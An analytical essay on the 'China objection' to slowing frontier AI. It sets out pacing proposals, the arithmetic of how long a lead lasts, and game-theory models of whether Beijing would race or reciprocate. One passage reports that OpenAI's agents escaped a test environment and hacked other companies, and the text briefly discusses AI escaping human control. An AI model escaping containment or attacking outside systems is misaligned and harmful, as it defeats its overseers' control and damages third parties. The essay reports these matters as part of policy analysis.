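# Would China race ahead or hold back if the West slowed AI?

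## The claim that a Western slowdown would hand AI to China

The China objection is the claim that the West should not slow artificial intelligence (AI) development, because China would not slow and would take the lead. American executives and politicians have used versions of it since 2017, at first to argue for funding and against limits on facial recognition, and later to argue against safety-testing laws and proposals for a moratorium. It became central to American politics in September 2026, when the heads of several leading AI companies called for slower progress and President Trump refused, citing competition with China.

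A few companies, called frontier labs, build the most capable AI models. "The frontier" refers to these models and the next ones in development. To make a model, a lab trains it on vast quantities of text, code and images, using many thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. The lab then trains the model further on particular tasks, tests it and sells access to it. The chips and the data centres that house them are known as compute. Several labs openly aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. Some expect superintelligence, AI far more capable than people in nearly every field, to follow. Labs also use their models to help build the next ones, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. Dario Amodei, who runs the American lab Anthropic, blames this loop for a sharp acceleration since the summer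 of 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) warned that it could outpace people's ability to understand and control the systems.

In this debate, "the West" mostly means the United States, where Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind lead. The best-known Chinese developers are DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba and Zhipu AI, and they let anyone download many of their models for free. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the American lead at a few months in research and about nine to one in compute.

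No single Chinese body decides how fast China develops AI. The top leadership of the Communist Party, the Politburo Standing Committee under Xi Jinping, sets the direction and can overrule everyone below it. The State Council, China's cabinet, turns that direction into national plans, including the 2017 plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) plans the economy and steers large investments, while the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology oversees the technology industries. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which belongs to both Party and state, regulates online content and public AI services. The Ministry of State Security handles espionage and counter-espionage. The People's Liberation Army, which answers to the Party and not to the cabinet, develops and buys AI for war.

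These bodies may want different things, and the companies have aims of their own. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Transformer's history of the race argument, reports that several chief executives of Chinese AI companies speak of reaching AGI. The NDRC, writing in the state newspaper *People's Daily*, instead compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. China may therefore slow in some areas and not in others. For example, the CAC could hold back a company's chatbot in the same month that the NDRC approved the company's next data centre.

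### The argument at full strength

AI is becoming a source of economic and military power, and a lead in it may grow once models help to build their successors. A slowdown that binds only American labs leaves Chinese labs free to catch up and then pull ahead. The danger that prompted the slowdown would also remain. If a careless builder anywhere can lose control of a powerful system, restraint by the more careful builder only changes whose system it is, and the West would give up its lead without becoming safer.

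Pradyumna Prasad and Nicholas Welch made an early and unusually complete version of this claim in *AI Race*, written for the newsletter ChinaTalk. They were responding to a 2023 open letter in which tens of thousands of people asked all labs to pause, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Prasad and Welch compare AI to the naval race between Britain and Germany before the First World War, rather than to a marathon, where position before the finish line hardly matters. The naval race had no finish line, because each side could always build more ships, so each had to keep up at every moment. They see two dangers in falling behind even briefly. China's economy could grow faster and open up a lead, and the stronger economy has tended to win long wars. China's leaders might also conclude, if they drew level with the United States but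 did not expect to stay level, that they had to move against Taiwan before they lost the chance.

Their framework also contains the concession that a temporary slowdown does less harm than it would if the first country to reach AGI won for good, because any loss is reversible in a race without a finish line. After 2022, many in Washington came to hold the more drastic view that AGI was close, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever had it first would dominate for a long time. The China objection can rest on either view, but a slowdown would do far more harm under the second.

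Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, the Trump administration's choice to lead AI talks with Beijing, said on 8 September 2026: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." He is quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a think-tank report that urges talks on a joint slowdown. Bessent added that if China pulled away on AI, "nothing else would matter", according to *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026). In June, he had already ranked a Chinese lead above every other AI risk, as Seth (2026) reported in *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*. Yet by early October he was announcing that the United States would propose a warning system for AI incidents to China, according to Stan (2026) in *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership*. He evidently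 thinks some arrangements with Beijing are possible, though a warning system would require far less of either side than a pause.

House Speaker Mike Johnson told CNN on 13 September that "China will overlap us" if the government regulates AI development (Murphy, *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*, 2026). Two days later he ruled out a moratorium because the country would lose its edge, but said that companies that wanted to slow down should do so (Reuters, *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge*, 2026). That day he objected more to regulation than to slowing down. But China would gain as much ground if the leading American labs all slowed by choice as it would if Congress ordered them to, so his two positions are hard to reconcile.

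Trump said "Whoever wins AI, wins" and called the labs' safety worries a hoax, according to Garekar (2026) in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. At a congressional hearing in June, lawmakers of both parties supported keeping the American lead, Quaggin (2026) reported in *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America*.

Amodei wants a slowdown but accepts a qualified form of the objection. His September essay proposed outside evaluators inside every frontier lab, then coordination among democratic countries, then an attempt at coordination with authoritarian ones. China's commerce ministry replied that the essay proved an American pursuit of "technological hegemony", according to Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. *The Race to What?*, a critical reading of the essay by Bauschard (2026), reports Amodei's condition that democracies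 can slow down only as much as their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party allows. Amodei agrees with Bessent that a Chinese lead would be gravely dangerous. He argues that Chinese projects would run the safety risks that American labs try to prevent, and that if they escaped those risks they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. In November he repeated that stopping or pausing is "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build AI first, while arguing in the same paragraph for slowing down (Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*).

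The two positions are compatible, as simple arithmetic shows. Suppose American labs lead by six months, a figure chosen only for illustration, and Chinese labs move at the pace the Americans used to keep. If American labs stop entirely, Chinese labs catch up in six months. If American labs continue at half speed, the gap shrinks by half a month every month and lasts for twelve. In general, a lead of L months lasts L/(1 − f) months when the leader runs at a fraction f of its old speed. On Amodei's view, then, the objection limits how much American labs can slow down, while on Bessent's and Johnson's it rules out a pause altogether.

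### Four premises, and what happens if they fail

Every version of the argument depends, though not equally, on four claims about China: that it wants to be first, that it has the means to overtake a slowed West, that nothing at home would hold it back, and that it would not reciprocate by limiting its own development if the West did.

If Chinese leaders mainly want AI for factories, hospitals and offices, an American slowdown gives them little reason to speed up. China could still overtake the United States by continuing at its current pace if American progress stopped for long enough, but the danger would arrive later and the West would have more warning.

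The claim that China has the means to overtake the United States matters most. Without enough chips, data centres and engineers, China cannot take the lead however much it wants to, and the United States could slow down without asking China for anything. Whether the claim holds depends on how much the United States slows down. China may have too few resources to overtake the United States if American progress runs at half speed, but enough if that progress stops. Parrack argues that the compute advantage gives the United States room for a moderate slowdown. Chinese progress may also depend partly on American progress. The US government accuses Chinese labs of "distilling" American models, which means training their own models on the American models' answers, and an American slowdown would leave them less to copy. *America First* also suggests that coordinated pacing of American labs would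 probably slow open models elsewhere, though it labels this as speculation.

If instead domestic constraints, such as censorship rules or the Party's fear of disorder, do slow Chinese developers, the United States could slow by about as much and keep its lead. This would give it only limited room to slow, because Beijing could ease those constraints once it saw a chance to get ahead.

China might accept reciprocal limits even if it wants to be first, has the means, and faces no constraints at home. In that case, a unilateral American slowdown would remain as dangerous as Bessent says, but a mutual one would become possible. The debate would then be about its terms and how each side could verify that the other was complying. Bessent's reason, "because the Chinese won't pause," is a condition that could change. The Center for American Progress reads his remark this way, though it allows that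 Chinese cooperation might not change American policy. It also gives a reason to test whether China would pause. A rogue AI that caused nationwide chaos could threaten the Party's rule, so Beijing may have a selfish interest in limits.

Even if all four claims are true, the conclusion follows only if a Chinese lead would be worse than whatever the slowdown was meant to prevent. Prasad and Welch attach that condition openly. They want the United States to extend its lead unless existential worries about AI safety become "overwhelming". Bauschard thinks that Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead without demonstrating it. He points out that a country can be ahead in benchmark scores and behind in robotics or in the number of factories that use AI, and that drones need minerals, components and trained units as well as a good model. His complaint is fair, but it weakens the case for confident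 talk of domination more than the case for ordinary caution about a rival's cyber weapons, and he accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues.

### From the pause letter to the lobbyists

The race argument is older than the pause letter. Transformer traces it to the State Council's 2017 plan. That year Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in public money. One official later concluded it was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook warned senators that limits on technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. The American export controls of October 2022, which limit sales of advanced chips and chipmaking tools to China, rested on much the same fear.

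In 2023 the signatories of the pause letter met the already familiar reply that a slowdown would hand AI to China. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also rejected a pause, but because he thought the models of the time were too weak to teach anyone much about making strong ones safe, so the extra months would be of little use. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that "the free world's very survival is at stake", and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website which told Californians that SB 1047, a bill requiring safety tests, would hand China the lead. The release of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 in January 2025 strengthened the argument. David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, cited it as proof that Trump had been right to revoke his predecessor's AI order. By May 2026, four months before Amodei called for a slowdown, Anthropic was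 arguing that democracies must lead in AI and should avoid squandering their advantage in compute.

Over these years people drew opposite policies from the same premise. The Biden administration concluded that China must not have advanced chips, while Nvidia, which designs them, concluded that America wins by selling its technology to the world. OpenAI's submission to the Trump administration's AI plan mentioned China more than thirty times and invoked it for every request, including looser copyright rules for training data. An argument used to support so many different demands invites suspicion. Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, developed that suspicion into a theory in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). He describes a "Regulation Sacrifice," in which states give up safety oversight because they believe speed will make them secure. He says it persists because companies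 prefer freedom to accountability and politicians prefer simple stories. In his account, it depends on three assumptions: that a lead lasts, that regulation seriously slows innovation, and that racing without safeguards improves security on balance. He disputes the first by noting that the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from nine to two percent in thirteen months.

That figure supports both sides. If leads disappear within months, it is foolish to give up lasting safeguards for one, but a slowdown would also use up a short lead quickly, which is Bessent's point. Abiri is also arguing against deregulation, not against a pause. A lab can submit to audits and incident reporting without losing much speed, so his evidence weakens the campaign against SB 1047 more than the worry about a real pause.

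A self-serving argument can still be true, and Transformer grants that some who make this one are sincere. Opponents of the slowdown also accuse its advocates of self-interest. Sacks called Amodei's proposal "regulatory capture", an attempt to protect an early lead with rules that hold back newer rivals, and said that the labs also feared lawsuits over cyberattacks. Karpf, who favours regulation, observed in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Amodei's company was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares when he asked everyone to slow down. Transformer discloses that its own main funder is a foundation with close links to Anthropic. Such commercial motives are a reason to check the claims about China. Transformer's more serious complaint is that few in Washington do, and that evidence about Chinese policy and industry is often missing from the debate.

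## What "slowing", "racing ahead" and "holding back" can mean

Supporters and opponents of a slowdown often have different measures in mind. A law that makes labs publish their safety tests might delay their work by a few days, while a ban on training would stop it altogether. China might respond differently to each.

### From paperwork to a full stop

The mildest measures are safety rules that cost little to follow. Scott Alexander, of the newsletter Astral Codex Ten, summarises two American examples, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. The laws require the biggest developers to publish a safety policy, not retaliate against whistleblowers, test whether their models can attack infrastructure or help to build biological weapons, and tell the government if the models can.

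A cap on research speed is a stronger form of slowing. Parrack defines pacing as deliberately running frontier research below its maximum speed while labs go on deploying AI, so customers keep what they already have. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that labs spend at most 15 percent of their compute on making models more capable. They estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay runaway self-improvement by about a year. The lab in their example now spends 64 percent of its compute this way. Its research would slow by less than the cut in compute, because extra compute brings diminishing returns. Parrack estimates that 3.5 times the compute makes research only about 1.9 times as fast, and at that ratio the capped lab would work at roughly half its former speed.

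Other caps limit the use of AI in AI research. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, suggests that labs use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier. Amodei wants a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic has adopted one of 14 days as an experiment. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) modelled these proposals and found that the legal waiting period would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept to it throughout, by about two weeks. Anthropic has also postponed training its next model by six weeks, but other research continues, and in Lifland's model this delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

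A full pause stops frontier AI from advancing. The AI Futures Project thinks a government could enforce one by making labs use all their compute to serve customers, leaving none for training.

It also matters who slows down. OpenAI paused its training in July 2026, after its agents escaped a test environment and hacked other companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). When one lab stops, its rivals can carry on, and the fastest of them sets the frontier. *Pacing the Frontier*, a July statement by 1,386 employees of frontier companies, therefore asked for tools to slow the whole frontier, warning that each company and each country is under intense pressure not to slow alone. In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers behind three state AI laws asked all frontier labs to agree on a common pace.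 Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, want a coalition led by the United States and China to halt dangerous advances.

### Four responses, and the reasons behind them

If the West slowed, China could speed up, carry on, slow as a side effect, or reciprocate.

China would be speeding up if it moved faster because it saw an opportunity in the Western slowdown. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) explains that China can train competitive models despite its limited compute by giving enough of it to a few priority projects. Beijing could concentrate compute further, but that would leave China with fewer labs and fewer models in use. China would be carrying on if it kept to its existing plans. It would slow as a side effect if the Western slowdown deprived its labs of something they relied on, such as new American models to copy, without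 anyone in China deciding to hold back. It would reciprocate if it limited its own development because the West had done so.

"Racing ahead" can mean that China tries to take the lead or only that it ends up there, as it would if the West stopped and China merely carried on. "Holding back" can mean that Chinese labs choose to restrain themselves or that they are unable to go faster. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* describes the second case, attributing the constraints on Chinese labs to American export controls and a shortage of capital. Alibaba, for example, plans to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. In November 2026, Ahmed wrote in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that export controls and a crackdown on distillation could leave Chinese models up to nine months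 behind.

Whether Chinese labs go slower by choice or because they can't go faster makes no difference to the length of a lead, but it matters a great deal for diplomacy. A lab that lacks chips will speed up once it gets them, and Beijing concedes nothing by promising not to exceed a pace its labs can't exceed anyway. Limits that Beijing chooses could outlast the shortage, though Beijing could also drop them within a week. Choice and inability can also be hard to separate. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* finds that Chinese developers compete on things other than raw capability, and attributes this to both industry constraints and government policy. Even a deliberate limit is not reciprocation if Beijing would have imposed it whatever the West did, as it might to control what chatbots tell the public.

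### How long a lead lasts

The rule that a lead of L months lasts L/(1 − f) months assumes that China keeps its pace. To let China's pace change too, take its present pace as the unit of speed, and let L be the months China needs at that pace to reach the West's present capability. After the slowdown begins, the West moves at a fraction f of that pace and China at a fraction g. After t months, China has covered gt and the West stands at L + ft. China draws level when the two are equal, which happens after

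L/(g − f) months.

If g is no greater than f, China never catches up. With a lead of three months, the possibilities look like this:

| What happens | g | f | Months until China catches up |
|---|---|---|---|
| The West stops, China carries on | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| The West slows to half of China's pace, China carries on | 1 | 0.5 | 6 |
| The same, but China slows as a side effect | 0.8 | 0.5 | 10 |
| The same, but China speeds up | 1.2 | 0.5 | about 4 |
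| The same, and China reciprocates in full | 0.5 | 0.5 | never |

Three months is a cautious figure for the lead. Freedom Frequency's *America and China* put it at six to nine months in November 2026, which would double or triple all the times in the table.

Most published estimates also measure something slightly different from L. They measure how long ago American models were as good as the best Chinese model is now, rather than how long Chinese labs will need to match the best American model. The second gap is longer when American labs move faster than Chinese ones, so using the first in the formula then understates the lead. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) compared the two in July, after Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. Kimi was about five months behind by the first measure, but the trend suggested that Chinese labs would need nearly eight more months, until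 March 2027, to match Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

The fraction f can be misleading too. An American lab that used to move faster than its Chinese rivals starts above 1, and can slow somewhat without losing ground. Pacing may also slow a lab less than it seems to. Parrack points out that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks or months, so a steadier lab might lose little time by comparison.

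### Where the arithmetic breaks down

The formula treats both speeds as constant, but AI now speeds up its own development. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) predicts that companies with more compute will be able to run more of the best models as researchers, which could widen the gap even if the ratio of compute stays the same. A leader that didn't slow down might pull further ahead, so a slowdown would give up that future gain as well as a few months of the present lead. The same feedback could help China if its labs reached the self-accelerating stage while American labs were paused. Then g would jump, and the last months of the lead would disappear much faster than the first.

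The West's lead also varies by task. In July, Kimi K3 was level with the American frontier in coding, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, and at the top of a ranking for building web pages. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, it was still behind an American model released seven months earlier. If the West had stopped that month, it would have started the pause with no lead in some kinds of programming and a lead of more than half a year in mathematics.

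Catching up also doesn't mean pulling ahead. Epoch AI says labs with little compute can compete by inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods, or training on the output of the leaders' models (distillation). Copying and distillation mainly help them catch up. They would have to invent faster than the leaders to pull ahead, and Epoch AI doubts they can do this against labs with ten times the compute, partly because testing new methods takes so much compute. Chinese labs might therefore slow down once they caught up with a paused West. The West could also resume at full speed. If Parrack's ratio holds, a leading American lab would then do research nearly twice as fast as a Chinese lab at the same level. But the West would have to notice in time that China was close, which could be hard because Chinese labs need not release their best models.

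### Would ordinary safety rules lose the race?

Alexander argued in 2025 that the safety laws then under debate would cost far too little to end America's lead. He estimated the required testing at about $25 million, roughly a thousandth of the tens of billions a future training run would cost. People at AI labs told him that staff, complexity and delay would bring the total to about one percent, and he allowed another one percent for later demands such as outside audits. With two percent going to safety, an American lab that could have trained a model ten times the size of China's best could train one about 9.8 times the size.

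The difference in time is tiny. Alexander equates a tenfold advantage in compute with a lead of one to two years. If smaller differences convert to time on the same logarithmic scale, losing two percent of compute sets the labs back three to six days. This delay happens only once, because the labs then continue at the same pace as before. Even if the rules slowed progress itself by two percent (f = 0.98), a three-month lead would last more than twelve years if China did not slow down. Alexander considers that he might be wrong by a factor of ten. At f = 0.9 the lead would last two and a half years, so the effect would no longer be negligible, and he accepts that many such burdens together could change the outcome of a close race.

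His argument refutes the claim that SB 53 or the RAISE Act would hand the AI race to China. It does not apply to a 15 percent cap on research compute or a pause, where f falls to a half or to zero. Alexander says that stronger rules might one day matter, especially if they arrived just as China solved its chip shortage. He also excludes from his argument laws that burden the schools, hospitals and small firms that use AI, because a lead in compute does not make up for slow adoption.

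Measures that give up little of a lead may also achieve little. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), likens the 14-day wait to driving through fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85. Taken literally, that is an f of 0.94. At that pace, a three-month Western lead would last four and a half years, but on Häggström's view the West would still be heading for disaster.

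### Would slowing American models slow everyone?

If Chinese progress follows American progress, as *America First* suggests, g falls whenever f does. Suppose the two countries used to move at the same pace and that a share d of China's progress depends on America's. Then g = 1 − d(1 − f). If d is 0.4 and the West goes at half speed, g is 0.8 and a three-month lead lasts ten months, compared with six if d were 0. If the West stops, the lead lasts five months instead of three. China still catches up eventually if any of its progress doesn't depend on America's, so the essay's hope that no treaty would be needed holds indefinitely only if d is 1.

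The AI Futures Project puts the raw American lead at four to eight months but thinks China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, which implies a g between a third and two thirds.

Even that may be too hopeful about the early months, because Chinese labs could keep learning from the American models already on sale until they matched them. They would run short of things to copy only as they caught up, so a pause would deprive them of little before then. China's dependence on American work is therefore a better reason to doubt that it would overtake a paused West than to doubt that it would catch up.

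*America First* also suggests that labs could slow their releases while continuing to make progress internally. This would give imitators less to copy and protect the lead, but it would fail as a safety slowdown because labs would still be advancing the most dangerous models internally.

### Telling the responses apart

After a Western slowdown, the best evidence that China was speeding up would be new funding, an order to pool chips, or a waiver of existing rules, provided it was not already planned. If budgets, training runs and releases continued as before, China would be neither speeding up nor holding back, however angry or friendly its officials sounded.

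If Chinese progress slowed as a side effect of a Western slowdown, Chinese labs would improve more slowly on steady budgets, especially in the fields where they had copied most. *America First* proposes measuring the share of each new foreign model's abilities that derives from public American ones, which would be useful, but nobody has this figure yet. Removing an obstacle can help show whether labs were unable to advance or chose not to. If they rush to buy chips as soon as they can get them, they were short of chips. If they can buy chips and still don't build a larger model, something else is holding them back.

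Reciprocation is the hardest to establish. A Chinese limit would have to stop something that Chinese labs were able and willing to do, and depend on a Western limit. Outsiders would also need a way to check it, which is why Scher and colleagues make verification a key part of their agreement. A speech about safety is weak evidence, since an official who did not mean it could give it just as easily. An order to a leading lab to abandon a training run would be stronger evidence, because a government that meant to race would lose by giving it.

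The size of the Western slowdown also matters. If China ignores a 14-day wait at one American company, that is only weak evidence of how it would respond to a pause by all of them. Lifland wants American labs to pause research as soon as possible, partly to show Beijing that they are serious before negotiations begin. If China still seemed determined to race, he would have them resume, as slowly as they could without losing.

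## When racing pays for Beijing and when holding back does

If the West slowed AI development, China's response would depend partly on what it could gain by racing ahead. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show which beliefs would lead Beijing to race or hold back, but it can't predict Beijing's decision.

### The prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and the security dilemma

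In the prisoner's dilemma, police question two suspects in separate rooms. If both stay silent, each serves one year in prison. If only one informs on the other, the informer goes free and the other serves ten years. If both inform, each serves five. Each suspect gets a shorter sentence by informing, whatever the other does, so both inform and serve five years instead of one. A promise to stay silent wouldn't help, because each would gain by breaking it.

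In the stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, but either can leave to chase a hare. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, a research agenda, gives each hunter 3 points if both hunt the stag and 1 if both chase hares. If only one leaves, that hunter gets 2 and the other gets 0. Each hunter therefore does best by making the same choice as the other. Game theorists call an outcome a Nash equilibrium if neither player can do better by changing course alone. The prisoner's dilemma has one Nash equilibrium, in which both players betray each other. The stag hunt has two, because it is stable if both hunters cooperate or if neither does.

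A security dilemma arises when one country's efforts to protect itself look threatening to another, which arms in response and leaves both less safe. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) notes that the problem is worst when nobody can tell defence from attack. An AI model that finds flaws in software, for example, can help a country repair its own networks or break into someone else's. Such fears can push two countries into a race that neither wants. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) warns that American talk of a race could provoke China into joining one. A Western slowdown might calm Beijing, though less so if American labs kept all their chips and could return to full speed at any time.

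In the essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Sarah Kreps argues, by contrast, that accelerating AGI could make relations between the great powers more stable. Rendall and colleagues grant that AGI might help monitor arms agreements and prevent miscalculation, but those benefits would arrive only after the most dangerous part of the race.

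### A worked example

Suppose that the West and China each choose whether to race or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 60 points. If one races alone, it gets 100 and the other gets 20. If both race, each gets 50. Any race, whether by one side or both, has a probability p of ending in a catastrophe that leaves both with 0. The numbers are invented, but they put the outcomes in a plausible order. On average, China would get:

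| | West holds back | West races |
|---|---|---|
| China holds back | 60 | 20(1 − p) |
| China races | 100(1 − p) | 50(1 − p) |

If the West holds back, China does better by racing when p is below 0.4, because 100(1 − p) is then more than 60, and better by holding back when p is above 0.4. If the West races, China faces the same risk of catastrophe whatever it does. Racing is then always better for China unless catastrophe is certain, because 50(1 − p) is more than 20(1 − p).

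When the risk of catastrophe is below 40 percent, the two sides are in a prisoner's dilemma. At a 30 percent risk, if the West held back, China's average payoff would be 70 from racing and 60 from holding back. The West faces the same choice, so both would race and average 35. When the risk is above 40 percent, they are in a stag hunt, and China should hold back if it trusts the West to do the same.

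How much Beijing needs to trust the West depends on p. If Beijing thinks the West will hold back with probability q, China should hold back when q is more than 30(1 − p)/(70p − 10). At a p of 0.5, Beijing would have to be more than 60 percent sure that the West will hold back. The threshold falls to about 38 percent at a p of 0.6 and 13 percent at 0.8.

Beijing must also guess what Washington believes. Suppose Chinese leaders put p at 0.6 but think American leaders put it at 0.1. They would expect the West to race and would race too, although they would much prefer that nobody did. If the West visibly slowed down, they would no longer have to guess, but they would still have to judge whether the slowdown would last. If they put p below 0.4, however, they would see the slowdown as an opportunity to pull ahead.

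Abraham and colleagues derive a similar dividing line without choosing numbers. In their model, one of two countries is certain to develop AGI. The first to do so gets A and the other gets B. Each has an even chance if both go at the normal pace, but if only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. If either country accelerates, both lose c, because acceleration makes AGI more dangerous. A country that accelerates alone gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) and loses c. If the gain is larger, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If c is larger, mutual restraint is stable, but so is mutual racing.

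If A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.25, for instance, the gain is 20. The gain would be smaller for a country that could hardly improve its chances by trying harder, which might be true of China while its labs lack compute. A deep Western slowdown would raise the gain, because an all-out Chinese effort would then be more likely to succeed.

Countries can also revise their choice over time. In a repeated version of the model, restraint is easier to sustain if AGI is unlikely to arrive soon, ordinary AI development brings large benefits in the meantime, and each side can punish the other for speeding up. Root (2026) is more pessimistic in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*. In Root's model, a single round between the United States and China ends in mutual sabotage, and repeated rounds, new "wonder weapons" and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike each make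 the outcome worse. Root finds possible grounds for cooperation only after adding dangers that build up over time, such as misuse and misalignment.

### What first place is worth

The 40 percent threshold depends on how the prize for racing alone compares with the 60 points for mutual restraint. If the prize were 70 points instead of 100, China would do better to match Western restraint at any risk above about 14 percent. If it were 300, China would do better to race unless the risk were above 80 percent.

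Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that winning the race would let a country dominate the others (*Against racing to AGI*, 2025). The leader might need a large lead, and rivals could prevent that by stealing its models or sabotaging its data centres. Like Bauschard, they add that military strength depends on having enough weapons. Rapid recursive self-improvement could produce a large enough lead, but it would also make the leader more likely to lose control of its own systems, in which case no country would dominate.

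They develop their case through four versions of the same matrix. Each row shows what a country gets:

| Stage of the argument | Neither races | It races alone | Only its rival races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The view of those who favour racing | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Racing is more dangerous than they think | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| First place may not bring domination | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Cooperation and deterrence reduce the dangers | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

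The first two rows are prisoner's dilemmas and the last is a stag hunt. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say only the order of the numbers matters, but that order is open to challenge. They count the extra danger only when both countries race, although a country racing alone could also lose control of its AI. If they had lowered the lone racer's payoff too, the danger alone might have turned the dilemma into a stag hunt.

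The last row also describes a unilateral slowdown poorly. Mutual restraint is worth 5 there because countries cooperate, for example on safety research and enforceable rules, or deter each other from racing. If the West slowed down without cooperation or deterrence, the third row would fit better, where China gets 3 whether it races or holds back. Their argument therefore supports a negotiated slowdown better than a unilateral one. They take no position on whether a country should race if its rival is certain to race, because they think that no rival's choice is certain and that restraint makes a rival less likely to race.

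Deterrence could make first place less attractive even without an agreement. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a standoff in which any state that tries to dominate through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt. If Beijing expected sabotage, racing alone would be worth far less than 100. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* replies that the threat isn't credible, because neither country could carry out the necessary attacks without nuclear weapons. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that better algorithms and hardware would eventually let countries build dangerous AI without large data centres, so sabotage could only delay them.

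### Whom a catastrophe would hurt

The worked example assumes that a catastrophe would be equally bad for both sides. That is reasonable for a superintelligence that escapes human control, or for a nuclear war over who gets to build one, but less so for a smaller accident, which might hurt mainly the country where it happened. If Chinese leaders expected a catastrophe to leave them with 40 points, they would do better to race against a restrained West at any risk of catastrophe below two thirds.

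Beijing might also think losing to the United States would be as bad as a catastrophe. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Hendrycks and colleagues that officials could accept a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind a rival, much as some Americans said "Better dead than Red" during the Cold War. If a catastrophe were worth 20 points to China, the same as being left behind, the threshold would rise from 0.4 to 0.5.

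A Party that prizes control might instead find uncontrolled AI worse than anything the United States could do to it. If it valued a catastrophe at −100, the threshold would fall to 0.2. If it feared American dominance more, so that being left behind was worth 0 instead of 20, the threshold would stay at 0.4, because China can't be left behind by a West that holds back. But at a p of 0.5, China would have to be about 71 percent sure that the West would hold back, up from 60 percent, before doing so itself. The Party could therefore fear American dominance intensely and still hold back, provided it was confident enough that the West would too.

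*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the assumptions used to justify racing to superintelligence also imply that racing is dangerous. Those assumptions are that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. If so, rivals would have reason to attack the project before it was finished. They might hold off if they thought they could win the race themselves, but the race would then be so close that nobody had time for safety. A superintelligence strong enough to defeat any army would also be the most dangerous kind to lose control of. Even if it remained under control, the few people in command of it could overthrow their own government.

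That last danger should worry the Party as much as it should worry any democracy. A Chinese company or general with a superintelligence would be a more immediate threat to Xi Jinping than an American lab. But the Party could respond by keeping control of the technology rather than by choosing not to build it.

In Katzke and Futerman's matrix, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these numbers, Beijing should hold back if it sees a better than one-in-nine chance that the West will too. In the worked example, racing alone is this unattractive only when p reaches 0.88. Katzke and Futerman say their conclusion requires only a mild preference for mutual restraint, but if the preference is mild, Beijing would need to be much more confident that the West would hold back.

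A government that fears extinction might still build superintelligence. Suppose it sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own system. If it abstains, it sees a 20 percent chance that its rival will build one and then either lose control of it or use it to dominate the government that abstained. If it considers those outcomes equally bad, it will build. To persuade Beijing to hold back on this reasoning, the West would have to lower Beijing's estimate of the second risk from 20 percent to below 10, presumably by letting China verify that the West is holding back.

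### A close race

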